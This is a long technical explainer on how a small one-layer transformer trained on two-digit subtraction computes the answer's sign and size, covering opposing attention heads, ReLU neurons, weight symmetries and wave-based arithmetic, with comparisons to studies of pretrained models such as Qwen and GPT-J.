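| 3 | a | Falling | 53% |

If the entries lay exactly on a line, the last column would show 100%. The entries for heads 0 and 3 had large, rapid waves on top of the trend. For comparison, the researcher also fitted lines for neuron 22, whose pre-activation has the wave pattern. These lines explained less than 5% of the variation for every head.

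These percentages are less reliable than the fit for the whole neuron. The sequel, *2 digit subtraction*, reports that the earlier calculation of the head-to-neuron matrix contained "a subtle bug", which the researcher had since fixed. It does not describe the bug or repeat the four line fits, so their corrected values are unknown.

The corrected matrix supports the general picture. *2 digit subtraction* re-examines heads 0 and 3 and finds that they still contribute to neuron 17 almost linearly, with only small waves on top. A more flexible curve, a line plus waves at a few frequencies, explains more than 99% of the variation for neurons like this one. The bug may therefore have made these two heads look less linear than they are. The sequel gives no corrected results for heads 1 and 2, which have little to do with predicting the number.

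The argument from the whole-neuron fit doesn't use the matrix, so the bug doesn't affect it. We can be fairly confident that the heads reading a and the heads reading b push neuron 17 in opposite directions. We are less sure that all four heads have the slopes in the table. The researcher could have tested this by removing one head at a time, or by fixing the attention weights at their typical values, but the post on signs reports neither experiment.

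### From the neurons to a sign

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each neuron has an output weight for every token, and the neuron adds its activation times this weight to the token's score. These weights come from multiplying W_out, the MLP layer's second matrix, by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores.

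The 512 output weights for + form one vector, and those for − form another. The angle between the two vectors is about 0.83π, or 149 degrees, so they point in nearly opposite directions. A neuron that raises the score of − therefore usually lowers the score of +. Most of the neurons that matter for the sign do both when b is larger than a.

The effect is easy to see in the scores. When a is larger than b, the score of + is about 20 and the score of − is about 0, and neither changes much with the numbers. When b is larger, the score of + falls in a straight line as b − a grows, and the score of − rises by about the same amount. The researcher summarises the scores with a rough formula:

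| | Score of + | Score of − |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ b | P | M |
| a < b | P − m(b − a) | M + m(b − a) |

P and M are constants, and m is a positive slope (not the slope of a head's line).

ReLU produces the flat part of this pattern. Neuron 17 has a pre-activation of −0.594 for 46 − 16 and −2.25 for 99 − 0, but its output is zero in both cases, so the model discards the information about how much larger a is than b. Without ReLU, the neuron would push the scores in the opposite direction when a is larger.

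Taken literally, the formula would get some close cases wrong. With P at 20 and M at 0, the score of − has to overcome a gap of 20 before the model answers −. Each increase of 1 in b − a narrows the gap by 2m, so the formula would get 50 − 51 right only if the slope m were more than 10.

Neuron 17 switches on "too early", at a − b = 5.25, which may help the model change its answer in the right place. If all the relevant neurons switch on there, they have been closing the gap for 6.25 steps by the time b is one larger than a, so a slope of just over 1.6 is enough to close it. A slope below 1.9 still gives + when a = b. This is a guess, because the post does not report where the other neurons switch on.

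### Why + is the default

The researcher also set the embeddings of a and b to zero, which removes all information about the two numbers and leaves only the biases and the embeddings that are the same in every problem. The score of + was then 18.6 and the score of − was 6.21. The model's accuracy was 50.5%, exactly the fraction of problems with the answer +, as expected if it always answered +.

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct token, averaged over the problems. Without the numbers, the loss rose about 100-fold from 0.068, which fits the two scores. The score for + is 12.39 higher than the score for −, so the loss is nearly zero when + is correct and about 12.39 when − is correct. Since − is correct in 49.5% of problems, the average loss is about 6.1, or 90 times the original.

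The model therefore has no separate test for a positive answer. It detects negative answers and otherwise falls back on +.

The researcher suggests that + became the model's default because slightly more than half of all answers are positive. This explanation seems weak. If the model used only the fact that + is correct 50.5% of the time, its best scores for + and − would be 0.02 apart, but the actual gap of 12.39 makes + about 240,000 times as likely as −. The gap is probably so large because the neurons that are active when b is larger work by overriding a default. The opposite arrangement, with − as the default and neurons that detect a > b, would probably work about as well. Training several models from different random starting points would show whether + is consistently the default.

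Larger models can show a similar bias toward positive answers. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight pretrained language models on addition and subtraction. Several, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, were almost always right on a − b when a was larger, but were right less than 5% of the time when b was larger. The models often gave the right number without the minus sign. OLMo-2-32B, for example, scored 14% on problems with negative answers, but 97% when the researchers ignored the sign.

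These models encoded the answer's sign internally. Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the final-layer activations of three models, and these predicted whether the answer should be negative with at least 99% accuracy. Instruction-tuned versions of the eight models got between 88% and 100% of the negative answers right.

The resemblance to the small model is loose, however. The small model outputs + by default when it lacks information about a and b, while the pretrained models had the information but did not use it in their output. Positive numbers in ordinary text also have no sign, so a pretrained model gives a positive answer by omitting the sign token, which the small model must always produce. The study did not examine individual heads or neurons, so it cannot show whether the mechanisms are alike.

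### Testing the linear neurons

The fits and plots show what neurons like neuron 17 do, but not whether the model relies on them. To test this, the researcher fitted the line c_1(a − b) + c_2 to every neuron and selected the 270 of 512 with a slope steeper than 0.001 in either direction. This threshold is low, since neuron 17's slope is 24 times as steep. The researcher then changed the neurons in three ways and measured how well the model predicted the sign.

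| Change | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 98.5% |
| Set the 270 selected neurons to zero | 3.79 | 12.7% |
| Set the other 242 neurons to zero | 0.069 | 98.53% |
| Replace all 512 pre-activations with their fitted lines | 0.080 | 97.93% |

The model needs at least some of the 270 neurons in the group and hardly needs the others. But the test doesn't show that all 270 matter. Many barely pass the threshold, and a much smaller group might be enough.

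The accuracy of 12.7% is also surprisingly low. A model that had lost only the ability to compare a and b could still get about half the signs right by always giving the same one. The ablated model must therefore have often output a number token where a sign belongs, or systematically chosen the wrong sign. One possible reason is that setting a neuron to zero removes its average output as well as the part that varies with a − b, and these averages may help sign tokens score higher than number tokens. Replacing each neuron's output with its average would have been a cleaner test of the comparison.

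A more informative test is to replace all the pre-activations with their fitted lines. This removes the waves and every other detail, so each neuron's input depends only on a − b. The model still gets 97.93% of the signs right. Errors rise from roughly 1.5% to 2.1% of problems, so the details have some effect, but 512 slopes and 512 intercepts are enough to reproduce almost all of the model's ability to predict the sign.

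None of these tests uses the head-to-neuron matrix, so the bug does not affect them. But they don't show how the heads produce the lines. That part of the explanation depends on the attention weights and the matrix.

### Comparing numbers in a pretrained model

All of these results come from one training run of one small model that did only subtraction. The sign of a − b depends only on which number is larger. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, makes this comparison. They asked it for the larger of two numbers, using 1,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, each in both orders.

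They traced the calculation by patching activations from one prompt into another. Suppose the model is processing the pair 3 and 10, and they patch in activations from the pair 60 and 10. If the patch works, the model answers 3 rather than 60, the larger number in the other prompt. The patched activations therefore carry the position of the larger number ("first" or "second") and not its value, which makes them comparable to the small model's + and −.

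The small model gives its answer at the "=" token, so heads have to bring in both numbers. In Qwen, a single head in layer 14 does most of the copying of the first number to the position of the second. The residual stream at that position already contains the second number, so no head has to bring it in. A comparison therefore doesn't require two opposing heads, since one head can oppose a term already in the residual stream.

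Hindupur and colleagues found that the model represents the two numbers along nearly perpendicular directions. The model adds these representations in the stream, so the opposition isn't visible there either, and the two numbers can cancel only in a neuron's input.

The neurons then make the comparison in two steps. In layer 14, some neurons respond only when the numbers fall in a particular range, and others compare the two numbers only within such a range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results, and some of them respond positively whenever the second number is larger and negatively whenever the first is. Qwen's neurons are gated, so their outputs can have either sign, whereas neuron 17 uses ReLU, which never gives a negative output.

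Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 neurons, six in each of the two layers, that carry out the comparison. When they held these neurons at their original values, patching the two number directions had much less effect on the answer. So in both Qwen and the small model, a head moves a number, the residual stream adds the two numbers, and MLP neurons compare them. But the small model's neurons mostly follow one straight line over the whole range of a − b, while Qwen first makes comparisons that hold only for part of the range.

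## How do opposite signs make a difference, and which signs are only conventions?

In the subtraction model, heads 0 and 1 raise the input to neuron 17 as b grows, and heads 2 and 3 lower it as a grows. If the two effects are equally strong, they add up to a multiple of b − a.

### From four heads to b − a

Suppose a number t adds mt + o to the neuron's input through head 0 or head 1 when that head attends to it fully, and −mt − o through head 2 or head 3. Suppose also that head 0 attends to b with the same weight A that head 3 gives to a. Together, heads 0 and 3 contribute

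A(mb + o) + A(−ma − o) = Am(b − a)

Heads 1 and 2 each attend with a weight of 1, so together they contribute m(b − a). The total for all four heads is (1 + A)m(b − a). The intercepts cancel, and so does anything a and b have in common.

The post on signs does not give the four slopes, so the numbers below are invented. The slope m is 0.015, the intercept is 0 and the weight A is 0.6. These values give 0.015 × 1.6 = 0.024, the slope measured for neuron 17.

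| Problem | Heads 0 and 1 | Heads 2 and 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 − 60 | 1.44 | −1.44 | 0 |
| 16 − 46 | 1.104 | −0.384 | 0.72 |
| 46 − 16 | 0.384 | −1.104 | −0.72 |

Adding the fitted constant of 0.126 to these sums gives neuron 17's pre-activations.

Heads 0 and 3 also give a weight of about 0.1 to the other number, which the post rounds to zero. Head 0 contributes m(0.6b + 0.1a) and head 3 contributes −m(0.6a + 0.1b). Their sum is 0.5m(b − a), which is smaller than it would be without the extra weights but still proportional to b − a.

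The straight line matters more, because f(b) − f(a) depends on b − a alone only if f is a straight line. If head 0 added any function f(b) and head 3 added −f(a), the two would still cancel whenever a = b. But with f(t) = t², for example, f(6) − f(5) = 11 and f(51) − f(50) = 101, although b − a is 1 both times.

### When the two sides do not match

Real heads will not match perfectly. Let k_b be the amount by which the neuron's input rises when b rises by 1, and k_a the amount by which it falls when a rises by 1. Each is a sum of attention weights times slopes. Leaving out constants, the heads contribute

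k_b b − k_a a = ½(k_b + k_a)(b − a) + (k_b − k_a) × ½(a + b)

The first term is the difference multiplied by the average of the two slopes. The second is what remains of the common part, which grows with the average of a and b and is zero only when k_b and k_a are equal.

Suppose the side that reads a is 10% weaker, so k_b is 0.024 and k_a is 0.0216. For 60 − 60, the heads then add 0.144 instead of zero. With the constant of 0.126, the neuron switches off at a − b = 5.8 when b is 0 and at 12.5 when b is 60. With exact matching, it switches off at 5.25 for every b.

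Unequal attention has the same effect as unequal slopes, and it also leaves part of the intercept uncancelled. If head 0 attends to b with weight 0.65 and head 3 attends to a with weight 0.6, then 0.05 × o remains.

The mismatch in the subtraction model is probably small, or at least rarely changes the sign. When the researcher replaced every pre-activation with a function of a − b alone, removing any dependence on a + b, the model still got almost all the signs right.

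### The intercept in the post's formula

The post first writes each head's share with its own slope and intercept, so heads 2 and 3 have negative slopes. For the final formula, it sets the slopes of heads 0 and 3 equal, does the same for heads 1 and 2, and puts the minus sign in front of a instead. The neuron's input is then a sum over heads 0 and 1 only:

A_0(m_0(b − a) + o_0) + A_1(m_1(b − a) + o_1)

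where A_0 and A_1 are the weights these heads give to b. Each term now stands for a pair of heads, one reading b and one reading a. Moving the minus sign is only a change of notation, but keeping the intercepts is not. The post describes the lines for heads 0 and 3 as opposite in intercept as well as slope, and exactly opposite intercepts would cancel. Equal intercepts would give 2o per pair. One o per pair fits neither case.

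The formula still works if o stands for the leftover constant, but then o is not the intercept of a head's line. The fitted constant of 0.126 must come from imperfect pairing or from terms that are the same in every problem, such as the biases and the amounts that heads 0 and 3 pick up from the minus sign and "=". The post does not measure how much each contributes.

### Measuring cancellation

For 16 − 46, the invented heads have a net contribution of 0.72 and a gross contribution of 1.104 + 0.384 = 1.488. Dividing the size of the net by the gross gives a measure of cancellation. The ratio is 1 when all the terms have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. Here it is 0.48, so about half of the gross contribution cancels.

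The gross, however, depends on which terms a researcher adds together before taking absolute values.

| Terms | Contributions for 16 − 46 | Gross | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head (1, 0, 2, 3) | 0.690, 0.414, −0.240, −0.144 | 1.488 | 0.48 |
| Heads 0 and 1; heads 2 and 3 | 1.104, −0.384 | 1.488 | 0.48 |
| Heads 0 and 3; heads 1 and 2 | 0.270, 0.450 | 0.720 | 1 |

If each opposing pair is treated as one unit, no cancellation remains between units, because it all happens inside them. Splitting a term never lowers the gross, so merging terms never raises it, and the net is the same under every grouping. In the earlier two-head example, head A's share of 1 was made up of 1.5 from one token and −0.5 from another, so splitting that head by token raises the gross from 4 to 5.

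Even the division into heads can be arbitrary. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, study what someone can learn about a model's heads by choosing its inputs and observing its outputs. If two heads compute their attention scores with the same combined query and key matrix, they always attend in the same way, so only the sum of what they write affects the output. Kim and Kim therefore merge such heads and drop any merged head whose sum is zero. A dropped pair could add 5 and −5 to a neuron, a gross contribution of 10, yet no input would reveal it. Exact matches are unlikely in a trained model, but heads that attend almost identically come close to this case.

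### Cancellation relative to what?

The gross also depends on the baseline. A share as defined so far is the difference between a head's actual contribution and zero. Researchers often subtract something else, such as the head's average contribution over many texts or its contribution on a chosen reference text. These are the invented contributions for 16 − 46 with three baselines:

| Baseline | Heads 0 and 1 | Heads 2 and 3 | Net | Gross | Ratio |
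|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.104 | −0.384 | 0.72 | 1.488 | 0.48 |
| Average over all problems | −0.084 | 0.804 | 0.72 | 0.888 | 0.81 |
| 46 − 16 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 1.44 | 1.440 | 1 |

With the average number, 49.5, as the baseline, both signs are reversed. b = 46 is slightly below average and pushes the neuron down a little, while a = 16 is far below average and pushes it up a lot. With 46 − 16 as the baseline, both sides push the neuron up, because swapping the numbers raises b and lowers a.

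The net stays at 0.72 in the second row only because the two sides' average contributions cancel. In general, a new baseline changes the net by the total it subtracts, as in the third row. For a fixed baseline, the net does not depend on how the contributions are grouped.

A claim that "half of the input cancels" therefore means little unless we know how the terms were grouped and which baseline was subtracted. The slopes are more reliable evidence of opposition because subtracting a constant doesn't change them. In all three rows, a larger b raises the neuron's input and a larger a lowers it.

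### Signs that can change without changing the model

Many sets of weights give exactly the same model. A sign in the weights is a convention if reversing it, and adjusting other weights to match, leaves the output the same for every input. The table lists several such changes and what they do to a head's share of a neuron's input.

| Change | Effect on the share |
|---|---|
| Reverse the signs of a head's W_V, b_V and W_O | None |
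| Reverse one coordinate of the residual stream throughout an RMSNorm model | None |
| Multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by c > 0 and divide its output weights by c | Multiplied by c |
| Reverse a gated neuron's input weights and output weights, but not its gate weights | Input share changes sign, gate share does not |

Writing b − a instead of a − b changes no weights, but it flips the sign of neuron 17's slope from −0.024 to 0.024. The minus sign in −0.024(a − b) therefore does not mean that the heads inhibit the neuron overall.

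**Inside a head.** Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, writes a head's output as

P(XW_V + b_V)W_O

where X holds the vectors the head reads and P holds its attention weights. Multiplying W_V and b_V by a number c and dividing W_O by c leaves this output unchanged. Kim uses positive values of c, but −1 works too. In the earlier example, head A's average was 0.5 and its W_O was (6, 2). Reversing both gives −0.5 × (−6, −2) = (3, 1), the same output as before. The sign of a value vector therefore has no meaning without W_O. Reversing only one of the two matrices would reverse the head's effect and change the model.

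The freedom goes beyond a change of sign, because any invertible matrix can replace c if its inverse is applied on the other side (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*). *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that two attention layers with the same output for every input normally differ only in the order of their heads and in invertible changes inside each head. The theorem assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads share a combined query and key matrix, which is true for almost all possible weights.

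Every change the theorem allows leaves the product W_V W_O unchanged, so the sign of a head's contribution to a given neuron's input is a fact about the model. Many current models encode positions by rotating the queries and keys (a method called RoPE). Tran and colleagues show that this restricts the possible changes to W_Q and W_K but not those to W_V and W_O.

Methods that use the separate matrices can give arbitrary results. Kim rescaled the query and key weights of ELECTRA, a text classifier, without changing any of its predictions, but the rescaling changed a common ranking of heads by gradient size. When Kim used the ranking to choose 22 heads to remove, the lists from before and after the rescaling differed in four heads. One of the pruned models was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, close to guessing. The size of a head's output before W_O, which Sandoval-Segura and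 colleagues used to find inactive heads, also depends on an arbitrary scale. The problem may be mild in models as released, since Kim could balance the paired matrices in eight public models with factors between 0.837 and 1.077, but some compression tools rescale weights on purpose.

**In the residual stream.** Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that each coordinate of the stream can change sign independently in a model with RMSNorm, as long as all the weights that read or write it change sign too. Neurons' pre-activations then stay exactly the same. In the two-head example, head A adds (3, 1) and the neuron's weights are (1, −2). Flipping the sign of the second coordinate gives (3, −1) and (1, 2), and head A's share is still 3 − 2 = 1.

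In a model with LayerNorm, the signs of the coordinates can only be reversed all at once, because LayerNorm subtracts the coordinates' mean, and reversing only some signs would change that mean. When Sweeney reversed coordinates independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, next-token scores changed by as much as 105.8. Permitted changes in seven other models moved the scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. So it makes little sense to say that a head "writes a negative number to coordinate 17" of an RMSNorm model, but a negative contribution to neuron 17 is meaningful.

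### Which signs a neuron fixes

Reversing the signs of a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias changes which inputs switch it on. A reversed neuron 17 would have a pre-activation of 0.594 for 46 − 16 and −0.846 for 16 − 46. It would be on when a is larger, and no change to its output weights could restore the original behaviour because, as Sweeney explains, ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). The same applies to GELU. Older networks often used tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Zhao and colleagues note that a tanh neuron's input and output weights can change sign together, so "excites" and "inhibits" have no fixed meaning for such a neuron.

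There is an exception for groups of neurons. Since ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, reversing a neuron's input leaves a gap of z, which is linear in the layer's input. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that several neurons can reverse together if a linear term makes up the difference. Sometimes no extra term is needed:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x + y)

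The three gaps here, x, y and −x − y, add up to zero. This requires exact relations between the weights of different neurons, so it should rarely happen by chance.

The size of a ReLU neuron's input is much less meaningful than its sign. Doubling the input weights and bias doubles every share, and halving the output weights then restores the model's original output. The researcher chose the 270 neurons that matter for the sign by requiring a slope steeper than 0.001, but multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by ten and dividing its output weights by ten could push it over this threshold without changing the model's output. A threshold on the slope times the output weight would avoid this problem. Rescaling also doesn't change the ratio of net to gross or the point where neuron 17 switches off, because the scale cancels in both.

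GELU does not have this freedom. GELU(1.5) is about 1.40, but doubling the input and halving the output gives GELU(3)/2, which is about 1.50.

In a gated neuron, the sign of a head's share of the gate is meaningful, but the sign of its share of the input is only a convention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both the input weights and the output weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The gate weights can't be reversed in this way, because their sum passes through the activation function. Reversing the input weights flips the sign of every head's input share, so it doesn't change whether two heads oppose each other.

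Gerstner and Schütze allow for this when they classify neurons by comparing the directions of their weights. They use the sign of the similarity between input and output weights, because the reversal doesn't change it, but ignore the sign of the similarity between gate and output weights. Similarly, the Qwen neurons that compare two numbers respond positively when the second number is larger, but in an equivalent model they could respond negatively and have reversed output weights.

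### Using opposite inputs to remove the activation function

Comparing two opposite inputs can recover a linear sum from beyond the activation function. For any number z,

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z, because the second term is zero when z is positive and the first term is zero when z is negative. GELU and Swish satisfy the same identity. For example, GELU(1.5) − GELU(−1.5) is about 1.40 + 0.10 = 1.50.

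Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, use this rule to recover the weights of a one-layer transformer from its outputs alone. Their model has one head, ReLU neurons and no biases, and the experimenter can feed in any vectors. The method compares the output for a list of vectors with the output for the same list with every sign reversed:

1. Each attention score multiplies two of the input vectors together, so the two minus signs cancel and the attention weights stay the same.
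2. The head averages reversed vectors with the same weights, so each neuron's pre-activation changes from z to −z.
3. Subtracting the second output from the first leaves z for each neuron, multiplied by the neuron's output weight.

The subtraction removes the activation function and leaves an expression that is linear in the head's output. Kim and Kim extend the method to several heads, where the subtraction leaves a sum with one term per head. To separate the terms, they input one token followed by many copies of another and vary the number of copies. As the number of copies grows, each head's attention to the first token falls at its own rate, which identifies its term.

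This works in theory but needs extreme precision. With outputs given to 180 digits, Kim and Kim recovered every head in all their tests. With outputs rounded to double precision and vectors of length 3, they recovered all the heads to within 0.01 in 99 of 100 models with two heads, 1 of 100 with four, and none with eight. A researcher who has the weights can calculate the shares directly.

In the subtraction model, swapping a and b does something similar with ordinary inputs. Neuron 17's pre-activation is 0.846 for 16 − 46 and −0.594 for 46 − 16. Half the difference between these values, 0.72, is the part that depends on b − a, and half their sum, 0.126, is the constant. If the heads were imperfectly paired, half the sum would also include the common part, (k_b − k_a) × ½(a + b), so plotting half the sum against a + b would show how well the heads are paired.

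The constant is also why the method needs a model without biases. After ReLU, the two outputs of neuron 17 are 0.846 and 0, so their difference is 0.846 instead of 0.72.

Subtracting the outputs can also hide what the neurons do together. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that the method fails when the neurons' linear parts cancel at the output. For example, two neurons with opposite inputs and equal output weights have the combined output ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. This is the same for z and −z, so subtracting one output from the other gives zero. But the pair still computes something useful. If z is b − a, the pair gives the size of the difference without its sign, which is the number the subtraction model has to give after + or −.

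## How is the size of the difference computed, in this model and in larger ones?

After the small model outputs + or −, it must output the size of the difference, which is 30 for both 46 − 16 and 16 − 46. *2 digit subtraction* traces this step from the attention weights to the final scores. One head attends to the larger number and another to the smaller one. Their contributions to many neurons rise and fall in waves as the numbers change.

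### The sign sets the order

The model predicts the number at the position of the sign token, one position after "=". There, the four heads attend as follows.

| Head | After + | After − |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | a |
| 3 | a | b |
| 1 and 2 | Roughly evenly to all tokens | Roughly evenly to all tokens |

Head 3 therefore always attends to the larger number and head 0 to the smaller. For both 46 − 16 and 16 − 46, head 3 attends to 46 and head 0 to 16, so the neurons receive almost the same input. The same weights can then compute 30 for either order.

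The researcher tested this description by making head 3 attend only to the larger number and head 0 only to the smaller, and switching off heads 1 and 2. The loss over all 10,000 problems fell slightly, from 0.0181 to 0.0168.

This also changes what neuron 17 detects. At "=", heads 0 and 3 help it respond when b is larger than a. One position later, head 0's rising line and head 3's falling line add up to about −m|a − b|, so the neuron responds most when a and b are close. The heads' matrices are the same at both positions, and only their attention differs.

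A wrong sign should usually lead to a wrong number, because the two heads would swap roles. The model gets 99.94% of numbers right but only 98.5% of signs, so the researcher probably measured the 99.94% with the correct sign already in the input.

### Contributions that go up and down in waves

The researcher used the corrected head-to-neuron matrix to plot how much each number from 0 to 99 adds to a neuron's input through heads 0 and 3. For many neurons, unlike neuron 17, this contribution oscillates strongly as the number increases, mainly at frequencies of 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48 cycles per unit. At 0.48, a cycle takes about 2.1 units, so the contribution nearly alternates between even and odd numbers.

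The researcher fitted each head's contribution with a line plus a wave at each of the three frequencies, and let the height of the waves vary slowly across the range from 0 to 99. These curves explained at least 97% of the variation overall, but about 90% for neuron 76, which the researcher called "a mess".

Two heads that add waves do not have fixed opposing roles. Suppose both add a wave of height 1 and frequency 0.39 that starts at its peak. For the numbers x and y, their sum is

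cos(2π × 0.39x) + cos(2π × 0.39y) = 2 cos(0.39π(x − y)) cos(0.39π(x + y))

If x − y is 9, the first cosine on the right is about 0.03, and the two contributions almost cancel, whatever the individual values of x and y. If x − y is 18, that cosine is about −1, and the contributions combine into a wave of height 2. The amount of cancellation therefore carries information about the difference.

A simpler formula describes the whole pre-activation when a is at least as large as b:

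m(a − b) + c + A_1 cos(ωa + φ_1) + A_2 cos(ωb + φ_2)

Each neuron has its own slope m, constant c, wave heights A_1 and A_2, and phases φ_1 and φ_2, which set where the waves start. The number ω is 2π times one of the three frequencies. When b is larger, the same formula applies with a and b swapped.

### From two waves to one difference

This formula has a wave in a and a wave in b, but the model needs a quantity that depends on a − b. Adding the two waves together can't provide it, because the sum still depends on both numbers separately. This is where ReLU comes in. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and |z| has a similar shape to z². Squaring a sum of two cosines produces their product, so the researcher used the approximation

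ReLU[A_1 cos(ωa + φ_1) + A_2 cos(ωb + φ_2)] ≈ ½[A_1 cos(ωa + φ_1) + A_2 cos(ωb + φ_2)] + A_3 cos(ωa + φ_1) cos(ωb + φ_2)

The product at the end contains a wave in the difference, since

cos x cos y = ½ cos(x − y) + ½ cos(x + y)

The neurons' output weights also form waves across the number tokens, at the same frequencies as their inputs. A neuron's effect on the score of token c therefore includes a product of three cosines. With a′ = ωa + φ_1, b′ = ωb + φ_2 and c′ = ωc + φ_3, this product is

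cos a′ cos b′ cos c′ = ¼ Σ cos(a′ ± b′ ± c′)

The sum has four terms, one for each combination of plus and minus signs. If φ_3 equals φ_1 − φ_2, the term with two minus signs peaks at c = a − b, the correct answer. Across many neurons that satisfy this relation but otherwise have different phases, the terms with two minus signs add up, while the other terms can cancel. The researcher suspected that the model's phases remove the terms containing a + b, but ran out of time to test this. In the plots of the scores for 0, 25, 50 and 75, the waves did seem to depend only on a − b.

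One frequency isn't enough to identify the answer. At a frequency of 0.48, two tokens 25 apart get the same score, because the wave completes exactly 12 cycles between them. At 0.33 it completes 8.25 cycles, so the scores differ. Neurons with a steady slope also help by raising or lowering the scores of broad ranges of numbers.

### Testing each step

The researcher replaced parts of the calculation with these formulas and measured how well the model still predicted the number.

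| Replacement | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0181 | 99.94% |
| Pre-activations rebuilt from the curves for heads 0 and 3 | 0.0341 | 99.68% |
| Pre-activations from the simpler formula | 0.0222 | 99.92% |
| Activations from the product approximation | 2.496 | 19.79% |
| The same, with A_3 multiplied by 2π | 0.091 | 98.79% |

The second row is the most direct evidence in either post that the split into heads is useful. When every neuron's input is rebuilt from separate head contributions (plus constant terms), the model makes only 32 errors in 10,000 problems instead of 6.

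The last two rows show that the step through ReLU remains unexplained. The researcher had no derivation for the factor of 2π, and the boosted formula can't accurately describe individual neurons. For a neuron with two waves of height 1 and no line, the best-fitting A_3 is 16/(3π²), or about 0.54. Multiplying by 2π raises it to 3.4, but such a neuron's output never exceeds 2. One possible problem is that the approximation handles the line and the waves separately, while ReLU acts on their sum. For example, if the line is high enough to keep a neuron on, ReLU leaves the waves unchanged and creates no product.

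Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out a similar step for a model that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. It has one layer, four heads and ReLU neurons, and every head gives a fixed attention weight of ½ to each number. Apart from a scale factor, a typical neuron's pre-activation is

cos(k(a − b)/2) cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)

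where k sets the frequency and φ is the neuron's phase. ReLU turns a cosine into a mixture of waves, including one at twice the original frequency. Yip and colleagues found that the phase of each neuron's output weights is almost exactly 2φ, which selects this doubled wave. The phases are spread roughly evenly over the circle, so the other waves average out across neurons. With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral:

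∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, and its value is largest when c is the correct sum.

Cancellation can also be a weakness. When the factor cos(k(a − b)/2) is near zero, the contributions of a and b cancel in every neuron with frequency k, and the whole group has almost no output. The model compensates with additional waves at twice the frequency, which reinforce each other in these cases. The subtraction model may use a similar method, with phases that preserve a − b instead of a + b, but the researcher did not check this.

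### Waves in pretrained models

Pretrained language models also use waves for arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models add numbers from 0 to 99, focusing on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They found that GPT-J represents a number as a line plus waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. These periods fit decimal digits, unlike the small subtraction model's frequencies.

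Twenty of GPT-J's 448 heads were enough to reproduce 84% of all the heads' combined effect on the answer. Eleven of the twenty, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry a and b to the last token. Five carry information about a + b to the output, and the other four do some of both.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then fitted the pre-activations of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. Their formula has a line and four waves for each of a, b and a + b:

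Σ_t [c_t t + Σ_T c_Tt cos(2π(t − d_Tt)/T)]

Here t stands for a, b or a + b, T is one of the four periods, and the c's and d's are fitted constants. When all the other neurons were held at their averages, the fitted values gave about 75% of the performance of the real pre-activations. In layers 14 to 18 the neurons depend mostly on a and b, and in later layers mostly on a + b. The small subtraction model has only one layer, so none of its neurons can receive a result that earlier neurons have computed.

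Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step in which GPT-J combines separate waves into one. They suspect that the neurons use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They tested subtraction only in the form a − 23. Copying their fitted representation of a into another prompt raised the correct answer's score by 7.05, while copying the model's full representation raised it by 7.45. Because the second number was always 23, this test can't show how GPT-J subtracts one variable number from another.

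One of their experiments suggests why a model would use waves. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and used it to add pairs of numbers. The line explained 99.7% of the variation but got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. Small errors rarely change which of two numbers is larger, unless the numbers are close, but they make an exact answer wrong. This may be why straight lines are almost enough for the sign in the small model but not for the number.

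Gated neurons can multiply two waves without relying on the shape of ReLU. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found 28 such neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that help with both ordinary addition and questions such as "what month is six months after August?" For the month question, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the layer instead left it at 86%.

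On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number mainly through the gate and the other mainly through the input weights. The two numbers then enter different weighted sums, so their contributions multiply instead of cancelling. In ordinary addition, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both sums, so the contributions can still cancel within each sum. Feucht and colleagues did not test subtraction.

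### Subtracting digit by digit

A model that receives each digit as a separate token can use a different method. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) covers 46 small models trained on addition, subtraction or both. The models trained on both compute each digit's difference and work out separately whether to borrow from the next digit.

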